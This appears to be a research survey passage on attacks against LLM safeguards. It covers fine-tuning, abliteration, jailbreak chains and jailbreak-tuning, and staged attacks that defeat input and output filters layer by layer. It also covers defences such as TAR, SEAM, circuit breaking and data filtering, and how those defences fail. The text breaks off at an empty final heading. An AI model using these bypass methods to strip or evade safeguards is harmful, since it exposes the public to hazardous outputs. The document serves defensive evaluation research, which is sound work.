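A crude judge can greatly inflate an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data and takes the best of four results. It succeeded 96% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% according to a judge that looked at content. For one model, 31 of the 50 selected answers merely translated the request back into English.

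Whether best-of-$N$ is the right measure depends on what the attacker wants. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts it with a stricter measure that counts a request only if every try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $N$ succeed with probability $p^N$. An attack that works 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it succeeds in all ten only 35% of the time. A single success is enough for an attacker who wants one answer and can recognise a good one, but an attacker who wants to publish a dependable model without safeguards, or to use one for a long task, needs consistency.

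### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues searched for the best single tampered model instead of the best answer to each request. Their main comparison covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some had only early training, others had also had safety training or other later training, and five were versions of one Llama model with added safeguards.

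Four of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on either harmless text or harmful examples, updating all the weights or using LoRA. A fifth uses harmful examples in French. Three more are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples together with a prompt attack. The last is an embedding attack.

For eight of the nine attacks, the researchers ran 40 trials on each model, using earlier results to choose later settings. This took 6,720 fine-tuning runs. The ninth attack needed seven to eight times as much compute per run, so they used one published configuration. Among the trials within their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score, they kept the most harmful.

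At least one attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. For most models, the choice of harmful training method therefore mattered less than the search for good settings.

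A high score after tampering does not always mean that tampering changed much. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it scored 0.64 before anyone touched it.

The results for larger models are preliminary. With 30 trials of harmful LoRA training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93. Both values were higher than those for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, so size gave no protection, at least in these two families.

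A longer search, or one with more resources, could find worse cases than the researchers found. When they gave one attack a larger set of harmful examples, its best score on a Llama model rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7. However, they appear to have used the same test requests to choose the best trial and to report its score, which may inflate the score slightly. Neither effect looks large enough to change the conclusion that every model they tested was vulnerable.

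### Harmfulness and lost capability

The limit on lost capability matters because a search that scores only harmfulness can select a model that has lost much of its capability. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by full fine-tuning answered 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% increased the harmfulness scores, most clearly for two of the smaller Qwen models.

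The researchers searched only for harmfulness and applied the limit afterwards, so some of the 40 trials used settings that wrecked the model. Searching for both harmfulness and capability from the start might have found models that were harmful and still capable.

Low capability can also look like resistance to tampering. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. The small model refused 12% of the time and the larger one 10%, but the small model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

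Hossain and colleagues also checked whether other skills fell along with MMLU-Pro scores. Across 48 model-attack pairs, a large drop on MMLU-Pro usually came with large drops in following instructions, conversation, maths and coding. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not track MMLU-Pro scores. The 10% limit is therefore a poor guide to whether a tampered model could still help someone in a laboratory.

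Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine the two quantities differently. They fine-tune a model on hazardous material and, every 100 steps, multiply its safety $S(t)$ by its capability $C(t)$. They then add up the products over the whole attack of $T$ steps:

$$\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

Here safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The product of the two is low if either is low, so a defence that makes the model useless scores poorly. Measuring throughout the attack also distinguishes a model whose safeguards last for 400 steps from one whose safeguards fail after 50.

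Of the 11 models tested, the one with TAR came last, averaging 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. That safety figure means it answered about 8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, so the score is not good evidence that it had lost dangerous knowledge.

Attacks that only change the wording of a request can also make a model's answers worse, and researchers disagree about whether this happens less with more capable models. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) used questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems, and found that some attacks reduced a model's usefulness by up to 91%. The size of the reduction had little to do with how often an attack succeeded, and it was just as large in more capable models.

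A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in Anthropic's models. Across 28 attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score on biology and other science tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort lost only 7.7%. Most of these attacks hid the request in a cipher, and the weaker models often failed to decode it, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers. The later paper also used the best result from ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker would.

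Tampering doesn't require the model to decode anything, so any loss in performance must come from damage to the model itself. Kuo and colleagues applied one preselected abliteration to every request. MMLU scores changed by 1 to 1.5 points in the plain Llama model and in the versions with SEAM and TAR. Instruction-following, by their measure, improved in the plain and SEAM models and fell in the TAR model. They also note that an attacker can keep an untouched copy for harmless questions and send only harmful ones to the tampered copy, in which case damage matters only if it affects the harmful task.

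### What tampering reveals about untried attacks

A search, however long, shows only the worst behaviour the tester found. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether tampering with a model could indicate how it would respond to attacks nobody had yet tried on it.

The researchers started with one Llama model with eight billion parameters and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology. They saved each method's model at eight points during training and added one published model, for a total of 65. They attacked each model with five methods that change only the input and six that tamper with the model itself. The six were two kinds of change to its internal activations, pruning (deleting the least important weights), fine-tuning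 on unrelated harmless text, and fine-tuning on biology papers, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights. An attack succeeded if the model then answered more questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology.

The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers then tested an input attack from the UK AI Security Institute that was kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning a model therefore gives testers a cautious estimate of what input attacks could extract, which could be useful even for a model that the developer plans to keep behind an API.

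The milder kinds of tampering better predicted which models would be vulnerable. Pruning, harmless fine-tuning and changes to activations all tended to work best on the models that input attacks broke most easily, although only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated clearly with the secret attack. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst input attack modestly improved its correlation with the truth, from 0.77 to 0.83, but did not consistently improve forecasts of the average input attack.

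The predictions carried over poorly to a different test of biology skills. All 65 models also share one ancestor, and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. In a parallel experiment on refusals, fine-tuning again beat the best of the five input attacks on eight of nine models, but nine models were too few to show whether vulnerability to one kind of attack predicted vulnerability to the other.

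The unlearning was easy to undo by tampering. The original model answered 70% of the hazardous questions correctly, and the best version from each unlearning method answered 24% to 32%. Input attacks raised the scores to at most 39%, while tampering raised them to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. The TAR model reached only 36%, but it could barely write fluently.

Che and colleagues say that all of this took at most 16 training steps, but their list of runs includes some with 25 and 50. The discrepancy doesn't affect their most striking result, that a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The examples came from biology papers outside the hazardous set, so the step can't have taught the models much of the tested material. Most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights.

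Fine-tuning also took little computation. By the paper's count, each fine-tuning attack needed at most a few dozen passes through the model, while the automated searches for a better input needed between 630 and more than 25,000.

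## Safeguards designed to survive modification

A developer who publishes a model's weights needs safeguards that keep working after someone changes those weights. This property, called tamper resistance, is different from resistance to harmful prompts because a person who tampers can change what the model does with text, as well as choose the text it reads.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) defines a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after any of a broad range of strong attacks has modified its weights. The safeguarded model must also stay useful, because a developer could otherwise meet the safety condition by overwriting the weights with noise. The definition assumes an attacker with far less computing power than the original training took, since anyone with more could train an unprotected model from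 scratch.

A model can resist prompt attacks well and still have almost no tamper resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues tested a Llama model with circuit breaking, a safeguard explained below. The model resisted prompt attacks before its weights were changed. After fine-tuning, the same attacks succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 73% for a version with only ordinary refusal training.

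### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attacks while the developer can still change the model. For hazardous knowledge, it starts with a basic safeguard that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward random values. It then repeats a loop 750 times. In each round, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how well the attacked copy still withholds the knowledge. It then adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will withhold more. The objective is

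$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{2}\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $a$ is an attack drawn from a set $\mathcal{A}$ and $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after that attack. The first loss is high when the attacked model has recovered the knowledge. The second is high when the model's behaviour on harmless text has drifted, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them. Working out exactly how $\theta$ affects $a(\theta)$ would mean differentiating through the whole simulated attack. TAR takes a shortcut: it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

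The choice of $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, it learned to make the loss spike in the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker then recovered. Training the attacked copies to spread their predictions evenly over many possible next words worked throughout the simulated attack.

An unprotected eight-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 70.5% of the questions on a test of hazardous biology. With TAR it scored 24%, about the same as guessing, and after 28 different fine-tuning attacks it averaged 31%. Models protected with four other methods averaged 57% to 60% after the same attacks. But even before any attack, TAR reduced the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.9%, a relative drop of 18%, while the other methods lowered it by about two points. Under TamperBench's rules, an attack that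 reduced the score on a related test by as much as TAR did would not count as successful.

TAR worked less well for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompt attacks succeeded against the TAR model 64% of the time, only nine percentage points less often than against the ordinary model. The TAR model's rating for conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

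SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, lets the attacker train the model but tries to make the result worthless. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker who takes one small step changes the weights by $-\eta g_a$. To a first approximation, the loss on harmless tasks then changes by

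$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the model gets slightly better at harmless tasks too. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposite directions, so that each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. Its full objective is

$$L=L_{\mathrm{ul}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{up}}+\beta\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

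The unlearning term $L_{\mathrm{ul}}$ makes harmful answers less probable, so the attacker has to take more steps, which do more damage to the model. $L_{\mathrm{up}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps the unlearning from ruining the model. When Wang and colleagues left out $L_{\mathrm{up}}$, the model scored close to chance before any attack. When they left out the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged the model's general abilities.

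SEAM reduces a model's general ability much less than TAR does. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 50.8% on four general tests with SEAM and 51.6% without it, and learned harmless tasks about as well either way. The model with SEAM stayed mostly safe after weak harmful training. The strongest attack lowered its average on the general tests to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them.

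Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score rises above 10% while its general score stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison achieved this, but an attack in another experiment did. In that experiment, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and then attacked the model with examples from the other categories. The weakest attack gave a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. The harmfulness score was still lower than the unprotected model's 27.1%.

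### Circuit breaking: scrambling the processing

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, targets the activations the model produces when it handles a harmful topic. The developer trains small add-ons at several layers. For an input $x$, let $h_0(x)$ be the activations of the original model and $h(x)$ those of the new one. With $x_b$ a harmless text, $x_h$ a harmful one and $c$ a weighting, the loss is roughly

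$$\lVert h(x_b)-h_0(x_b)\rVert+c\,\max\big(0,\cos(h(x_h),h_0(x_h))\big)$$

The first part of the loss preserves how the model processes harmless text. The second falls to zero once the new activations for harmful text are at right angles to the old ones. Later layers then no longer receive the pattern they learned to use, and the model tends to produce nonsense on the harmful topic instead of a refusal.

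These safeguards are applied after the model has learned the material, and they make only shallow changes to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned circuit-broken models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology, and the models quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology.

### Data filtering: keeping the knowledge out

In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tested a different idea, removing dangerous text before training begins. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon.

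The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. In the stronger version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which cut 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. In the weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored many of them, so only 5% of that phase's documents were removed. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers saw no drop in performance on tests unrelated to biology. The main drawback was the loss of harmless scientific text, as Casper and colleagues note that the filter removed many benign documents.

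The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards the researchers added to other models after training withstood. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' scores. One attack on the models' internal activations raised their scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on a version of the test that hides the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

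Adding documents full of false biology to the training data as a further safeguard gave no clear benefit, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. Perhaps text that only resembled real biology was enough to help the models guess.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Circuit-broken models did badly even then, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes a topic wherever the information comes from. The two methods therefore complement each other, and models with both also resisted attacks that put worked examples in the prompt. But this protection lasts only while the circuit breaking stays intact, and an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied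 documents defeated every defence in the study.

Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but works less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, or for niche topics within a field that the model otherwise learns. It is unclear whether filtering can help when a dangerous skill is nearly the same as a useful one, as with attacking and defending computer systems.

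### How the claims held up

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and RepNoise, a safeguard that pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise. They used the defenders' models, code and attack settings, and changed only the order of the attacker's training examples, which they shuffled so that repeated runs would differ. They ran each attack five times.

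The original paper reported that two of three attacks on TAR failed completely and that the third recovered a score of about 45%. In the new runs, all three attacks exceeded 60% at least once, close to the score of the unprotected model. The original figures were within the range of the new results, so the defenders had reported them accurately but had run each attack only once. For RepNoise, at two of the three training speeds, the worst of five runs was about as harmful as the same attack on an unprotected model.

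Qi and colleagues also found out why TAR had seemed to work. In the first few steps of an attack on the protected model, the gradients were enormous, which probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. Attacks that began with smaller steps avoided this problem and succeeded consistently. TAR may therefore have depended mostly on instability early in the attacker's training, even though its designers had chosen their loss to prevent that instability.

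TAR had not removed the hazardous knowledge either. Fine-tuning the model on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone largely restored its score on the hazardous questions. With an early version of the model, putting the questions in its normal chat format and reading its full answers raised the score from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version fixed this but was overly cautious with harmless biology questions.

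The defenders' reporting also made TAR look stronger. Of the 28 attacks behind the average of 31%, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same text, with different settings. That average is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker will use whichever attack works best.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to training on thousands of examples or more, but the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred training steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues got even lower figures when they varied the speed of training. They retrained each model until it answered more than 60% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. The table shows some of their results at the fastest speed they tried.

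| Model | Score before retraining | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no safeguard | 48% | 10 |
| Llama with circuit breaking | 25% | 23 |
| Llama with TAR | 29% | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance model, stronger filter | 41% | 126 |

The last row is evidence against the 10,000-step claim but doesn't refute it. The unprotected Llama model also gained more than 12 points in ten steps, which is too few to teach it much biology, so some of the improvement must have come from learning how to answer the test. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to exclude this effect by dropping questions that models could guess from the options alone, after finding that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. The filtered model also has a different design from the Llama models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues ran their long attack at a single training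 speed, so their 10,000-step figure applies to that attack and is not a minimum for all attacks.

### Filtering in larger models

*Deep Ignorance* compares filtered and unfiltered training in 6.9-billion-parameter models, which seem to be the largest with a published comparison of this kind. Casper and colleagues mention a test that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss. It is hard to know why, because developers rarely say how much text they removed.

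In smaller experiments, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the tokens about medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing power to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model, and over 7,000 times less to match the token-filtered one. Both ratios grew with model size.

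These ratios describe how little a filtered model knows, but a larger gap does not necessarily take longer to close. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), also using medicine, measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker needs to make a filtered model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. For document filtering, the attacker needed 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters and 100,000 at one billion, so filtering became no harder to undo as models grew.

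Their own method trains the model on the filtered text, but occasionally shows it some of the removed documents and changes the weights to make its predictions of them worse. At one billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This advantage grew steadily with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model, and the method did little harm to general abilities.

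Even after this 20-fold increase, the attacker needed only roughly 0.01% of the about 20 billion tokens that the one-billion-parameter model was trained on. Measuring recovery by how well a model predicts medical papers may make all these defences look weaker than they are, because the model can improve by picking up the papers' style. On medical questions, the actively suppressed model scored lower than the model with document filtering alone throughout a longer attack.

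Another proposal is to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this only on models of up to 254 million parameters. According to the paper, the method would probably share filtering's weakness when an attacker supplies the missing information.

### Why defences miss other kinds of attack

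TAR's objective averages over a set of simulated attacks, $\mathcal{A}$, and does not train the model to resist attacks outside that set. The attacks in the set update all the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR failed against the two of their 28 attacks that trained a small add-on instead, as LoRA does. They expected that targeted patches could fix this, as such patches had fixed earlier weaknesses. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a much wider mix of tampering attacks, though they add that methods applied after training may have fundamental limits. Patching also works only before release, and the attacker chooses a method after it.

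SEAM has a similar weakness. It makes a model degrade when an attacker's training follows the gradient of harmful examples. Abliteration and prefilling involve no training, so they don't trigger this damage. This explains how Kuo and colleagues could break a SEAM model with abliteration and leave its general knowledge almost intact.

Filtering is less tied to any particular attack, because it removes the knowledge that all of these attacks rely on. An attacker has to supply that knowledge through training or in the prompt, which leaves fewer attacks to defend against. For the same reason, filtering does little against harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive messages.

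### A mathematical limit

Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on defences that slow fine-tuning. Training speed depends on curvature, or how sharply the gradient changes as the weights change. Where curvature is high, training becomes unstable unless it takes tiny steps. The whole model usually shares one step size, so a few weights with extreme curvature can slow the training of all the others.

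A developer can create such curvature without changing the model's outputs. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, with $u=v=1$. Changing these to $u=1000$ and $v=0.001$ leaves the product the same, but makes the output a thousand times more sensitive to $v$ and the curvature with respect to $v$ a million times higher. Rosati and colleagues did the equivalent to a few layers of a Llama model. This barely changed the model's ordinary test scores, but with a large enough multiplier, every attempt to fine-tune the model, whether for harmful or harmless purposes, left it unusable.

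An attacker who understands the trick can reverse it. If a layer stretches some inputs by a factor of $M$, the attacker can replace it with $k$ layers that each stretch them by only

$$M^{1/k}$$

The attacker can split a factor of $M$ into $k$ smaller factors, so that a factor of a million becomes three factors of 100. For a model with $n$ layers, this adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers. The attacker's work therefore grows in proportion to $k$, while the defender must raise $M$ exponentially to keep up. In a test on a small model with every layer protected, the attacker had to make the model up to ten times larger, but the time per training step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

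Rosati and colleagues conclude that no defence that only slows training can offer security against a capable attacker. Their proof covers defences that reshape the curvature of the loss, and they rely on earlier research to rule out other ways of slowing training, such as starting the attacker far from a good solution. The proof doesn't cover filtering of training data, because filtering changes what the model knows, and splitting layers can't replace text the model never read.

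### Is it enough to raise the attacker's costs?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so the practical goal is to make that fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. One common certificate guarantees only that a safe will withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the guarantee is useful because it is specific.

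A safe that resists a burglar for fifteen minutes is useful because a guard or the police may arrive in that time. Nobody is likely to interrupt a person modifying a downloaded model, so the delay has to deter by its cost alone, and so far the cost is low. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. They used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the amount in the model's original training data. Casper and colleagues think that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

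The attack also has to be carried out only once, because the attacker can then publish the stripped model for everyone else. A defence that multiplies the cost of an attack by 20 will therefore do little unless it deters nearly everyone able and willing to make and share such a model. Rosati and colleagues expect that even forcing attackers to spend substantial sums on training would stop only those with little skill or money, not a state that wants weapons.

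Computing power may not be an attacker's main difficulty, though. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models using about 24,000 relevant documents that other researchers had already collected. A real attacker would have to find such material and judge whether it was accurate, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. It could be a serious one for a novice. Someone who can gather the right documents also has less need of the model, a point O'Brien and colleagues make about attackers who let a model search the web. This suggests that filtering is more likely than TAR or SEAM to hinder attackers meaningfully, because it forces them to supply knowledge as well as computing power.

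The case for making safeguards harder to remove is strongest when a company fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data, with no intent to remove them. A defence that survives this kind of training prevents accidents even if an expert could defeat it in an afternoon. The filtered models' defences did survive it.

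## How attacks are combined

A combined attack uses two or more attacks on the same model or task. Researchers also call such attacks compositional, staged or ensemble attacks, and the names say little about how the parts fit together. There are four main ways:

- A chain applies one attack to the result of another. For example, an attacker can abliterate a model and then prefill the edited model's answers.
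- A choice means trying several attacks separately and keeping whichever works. The best-of-$N$ searches described earlier are choices.
- A staged attack has a separate part for each barrier, such as a filter and the model's own refusal, and it works only if every part does.
- A division of work gives different parts of a task to different models.

The kinds can overlap, since an attacker may carry out a staged attack as a chain. But they follow different arithmetic. Suppose that $k$ attacks, used alone, succeed on shares $p_1,\dots,p_k$ of the requests. A choice among them succeeds on a share $P$ that satisfies

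$$\max_j p_j\;\le\;P\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\sum_j p_j\Big)$$

A choice therefore never does worse than its best member. A chain can do worse than its best part, because one part can interfere with another, but it can also succeed on requests where each part fails alone.

### When a second attack should help

Adding an attack should help only if it removes a barrier that the first attack leaves standing. Let $B$ be the set of barriers between a request and a useful harmful answer. It might include the model's refusal, a filter around the model, or the model's lack of the necessary knowledge. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sets of barriers that two attacks remove. If the attacks don't interfere with each other, using both succeeds when

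$$B\subseteq R_1\cup R_2$$

Let $B$ be the set of obstacles an attacker must remove, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sets of obstacles that two attacks remove. Combining the attacks requires $B\subseteq R_1\cup R_2$. Using only one at a time requires $B\subseteq R_1$ or $B\subseteq R_2$, which is stricter. For example, if the obstacles are refusal and missing knowledge, and each attack removes only one of them, trying the attacks separately will fail no matter how often the attacker repeats them. If everything in $R_2$ is already in $R_1$, the second attack adds nothing.

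Kuo and colleagues similarly suggest that layering more "orthogonal" attacks could raise success rates further. It is hard to know how many attacks differ in this sense. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on nine models trained to refuse, and found that three underlying factors accounted for 96% of the variation in success. That suggests the attacks overlap a lot, but testing only nine models can't reveal many separate factors. The result also covers only which models are vulnerable, and two attacks that break the same models might still work on different requests.

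### Combined prompts

The best-known early evidence for combining attacks comes from models whose weights were not public. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 through their ordinary interfaces and proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is that a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse. The other is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand, so the model may answer a request in an unusual form instead of refusing it.

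The researchers built simple attacks from each idea and then chained them, so that each attack rewrote the previous attack's version of the request. The table shows how often the models gave an on-topic answer to 32 harmful requests.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Dictating how the answer begins | 22% | 0% |
| Ruling out the usual words of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
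| Encoding the request | 34% | 38% |
| All three together | 56% | 66% |
| All three, with a demand about style | 69% | 84% |
| The same, with further demands about content and format | 94% | 81% |
| Whichever of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The last row is a choice among attacks, and the three above it are chains. On Claude, the three simple techniques succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 requests, so a choice among them could have succeeded on at most 17. The chain succeeded on 21, including at least four requests on which none of the three techniques worked alone. GPT-4's results don't support the same conclusion, because the three separate success rates add up to 81%, well above the chain's 56%.

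The two strongest chains worked about as well on 317 new requests, with success rates between 86% and 93%. Wei and colleagues labelled the answers by hand but did not score their quality, so these figures measure only how often the chains got a model to comply.

The chains did not work on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't read the encoded text. A popular role-play attack, by contrast, succeeded on 97% of requests to the same model. Adding a technique can therefore weaken an attack if the model can't do what the technique requires.

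### Jailbreak-tuning

Jailbreak-tuning combines a change to the weights with a change to the request. The attacker fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that all include the same prompt-level trick, then uses that trick in later requests. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models through commercial fine-tuning services. The version whose trick set helpfulness against refusal scored close to the maximum on StrongREJECT for every model in their main comparison. Three of the four OpenAI models they checked had about the same MMLU score after fine-tuning.

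The order of the steps mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on plain harmful examples and added the trick only afterwards, they got part of the effect. The tricks generally did little on models without any fine-tuning. Training on the trick evidently makes the model more susceptible to it. Tricks that worked better on models that had not been fine-tuned also tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning, though Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points.

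Adding a harmless style instruction to both the fine-tuning examples and the requests raised GPT-4o's score from about 0.35, with harmful fine-tuning alone, to at least 0.7. The instruction removes no barrier by itself, so the simple rule about barriers doesn't predict this result. Perhaps a distinctive cue makes compliance easier to learn from a few harmful examples hidden among many harmless ones. The effect was inconsistent in the Llama and Qwen models.

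TamperBench found a much smaller benefit when training only on harmful examples, which it did because nobody screens the data used on a private copy. The version that was strongest on 14 of its 21 models beat plain harmful fine-tuning by only 0.02 on average. The version with a trigger phrase averaged 0.79 and the one with a style instruction averaged 0.76, both below plain fine-tuning.

The trick may help mainly when training leaves some refusal in place, which would explain the difference. An attacker who must hide a few harmful examples from a provider's screening can train the model less strongly, so more refusal remains for the trick to remove. Experiments by Murphy and colleagues on one Llama and one Qwen model fit this explanation. All the attacks scored about the same when the training was very weak or very strong, and the choice of trick made a clear difference only in between.

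### Fine-tuning with supplied documents

*Deep Ignorance* provides the clearest case of two attacks removing different barriers. O'Brien and colleagues tested models protected by data filtering, circuit breaking or both against fine-tuning, a relevant document in the prompt, and the two attacks combined.

| Defence | Fine-tuning alone | Documents alone | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Withstood | Failed | Failed |
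| Circuit breaking | Failed | Withstood | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Withstood | Withstood | Failed |

The bottom row shows why testing attacks one at a time can mislead. Each attack failed alone on the doubly defended model because of the barrier that the other one removes. When the two were combined, fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the document then supplied the knowledge that filtering had kept out. A developer who tried each attack only separately would have concluded that the model was safe from both.

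The experiment shows less about practical danger, because O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions so that a non-expert with the document could answer them easily. The combined attack restored the models' ability to read and use a passage about hazardous biology, which is a much weaker ability than solving a problem the passage doesn't cover.

### Staging an attack on layers of filters

Providers of API-served models rely on layers of safeguards. These layers may stop general-purpose attacks but not a staged attack, which uses a separate attack prepared for each layer. As a hypothetical example, if a general-purpose attack has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, its chance of getting past all three is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. If a staged attack has a 90% chance at each layer, its chance of getting past all three is $0.9^3$, or about 73%.

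McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested this on a system they built themselves from open-weight models. An input filter $f$ scored each request $q$, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model $m$ answered it, and an output filter $g$ scored the answer. The user received the answer only if both scores were below their thresholds:

$$f(q)<s\quad\text{and}\quad g(m(q))<t$$

The filters were strict enough to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than most businesses would accept. On a set of severely harmful requests, none of three existing attacks succeeded against the strongest version, but the staged attack succeeded on 71%. It combined a rewording aimed at the model, text that misled the input filter, and text that the model would repeat in its answer to mislead the output filter.

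The attackers did not use the weights of any part of this system, but they needed to know which layer had blocked each attempt so that they could attack the layers one at a time. McKenzie and colleagues note that the Claude 4 Opus service revealed this at the time. They recommend that providers make all refusals look alike and run every request through all the layers, so that response times don't reveal which layer blocked a request.

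The gap between 0% and 71% overstates the benefit of staging. Some of the gain came from searching, because the staged attack used 507 hours of computing on high-end chips to look for weaknesses in the filters, while the existing attacks did not adapt to them. The 71% is also the best result among four finished combinations, and it counts a request as answered if any of 40 rewordings worked. The parts also interfered with one another. Without the filters, the staged attack did worse than the rewording alone, because the extra text sometimes distracted the model from the question.

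### Dividing a task between models

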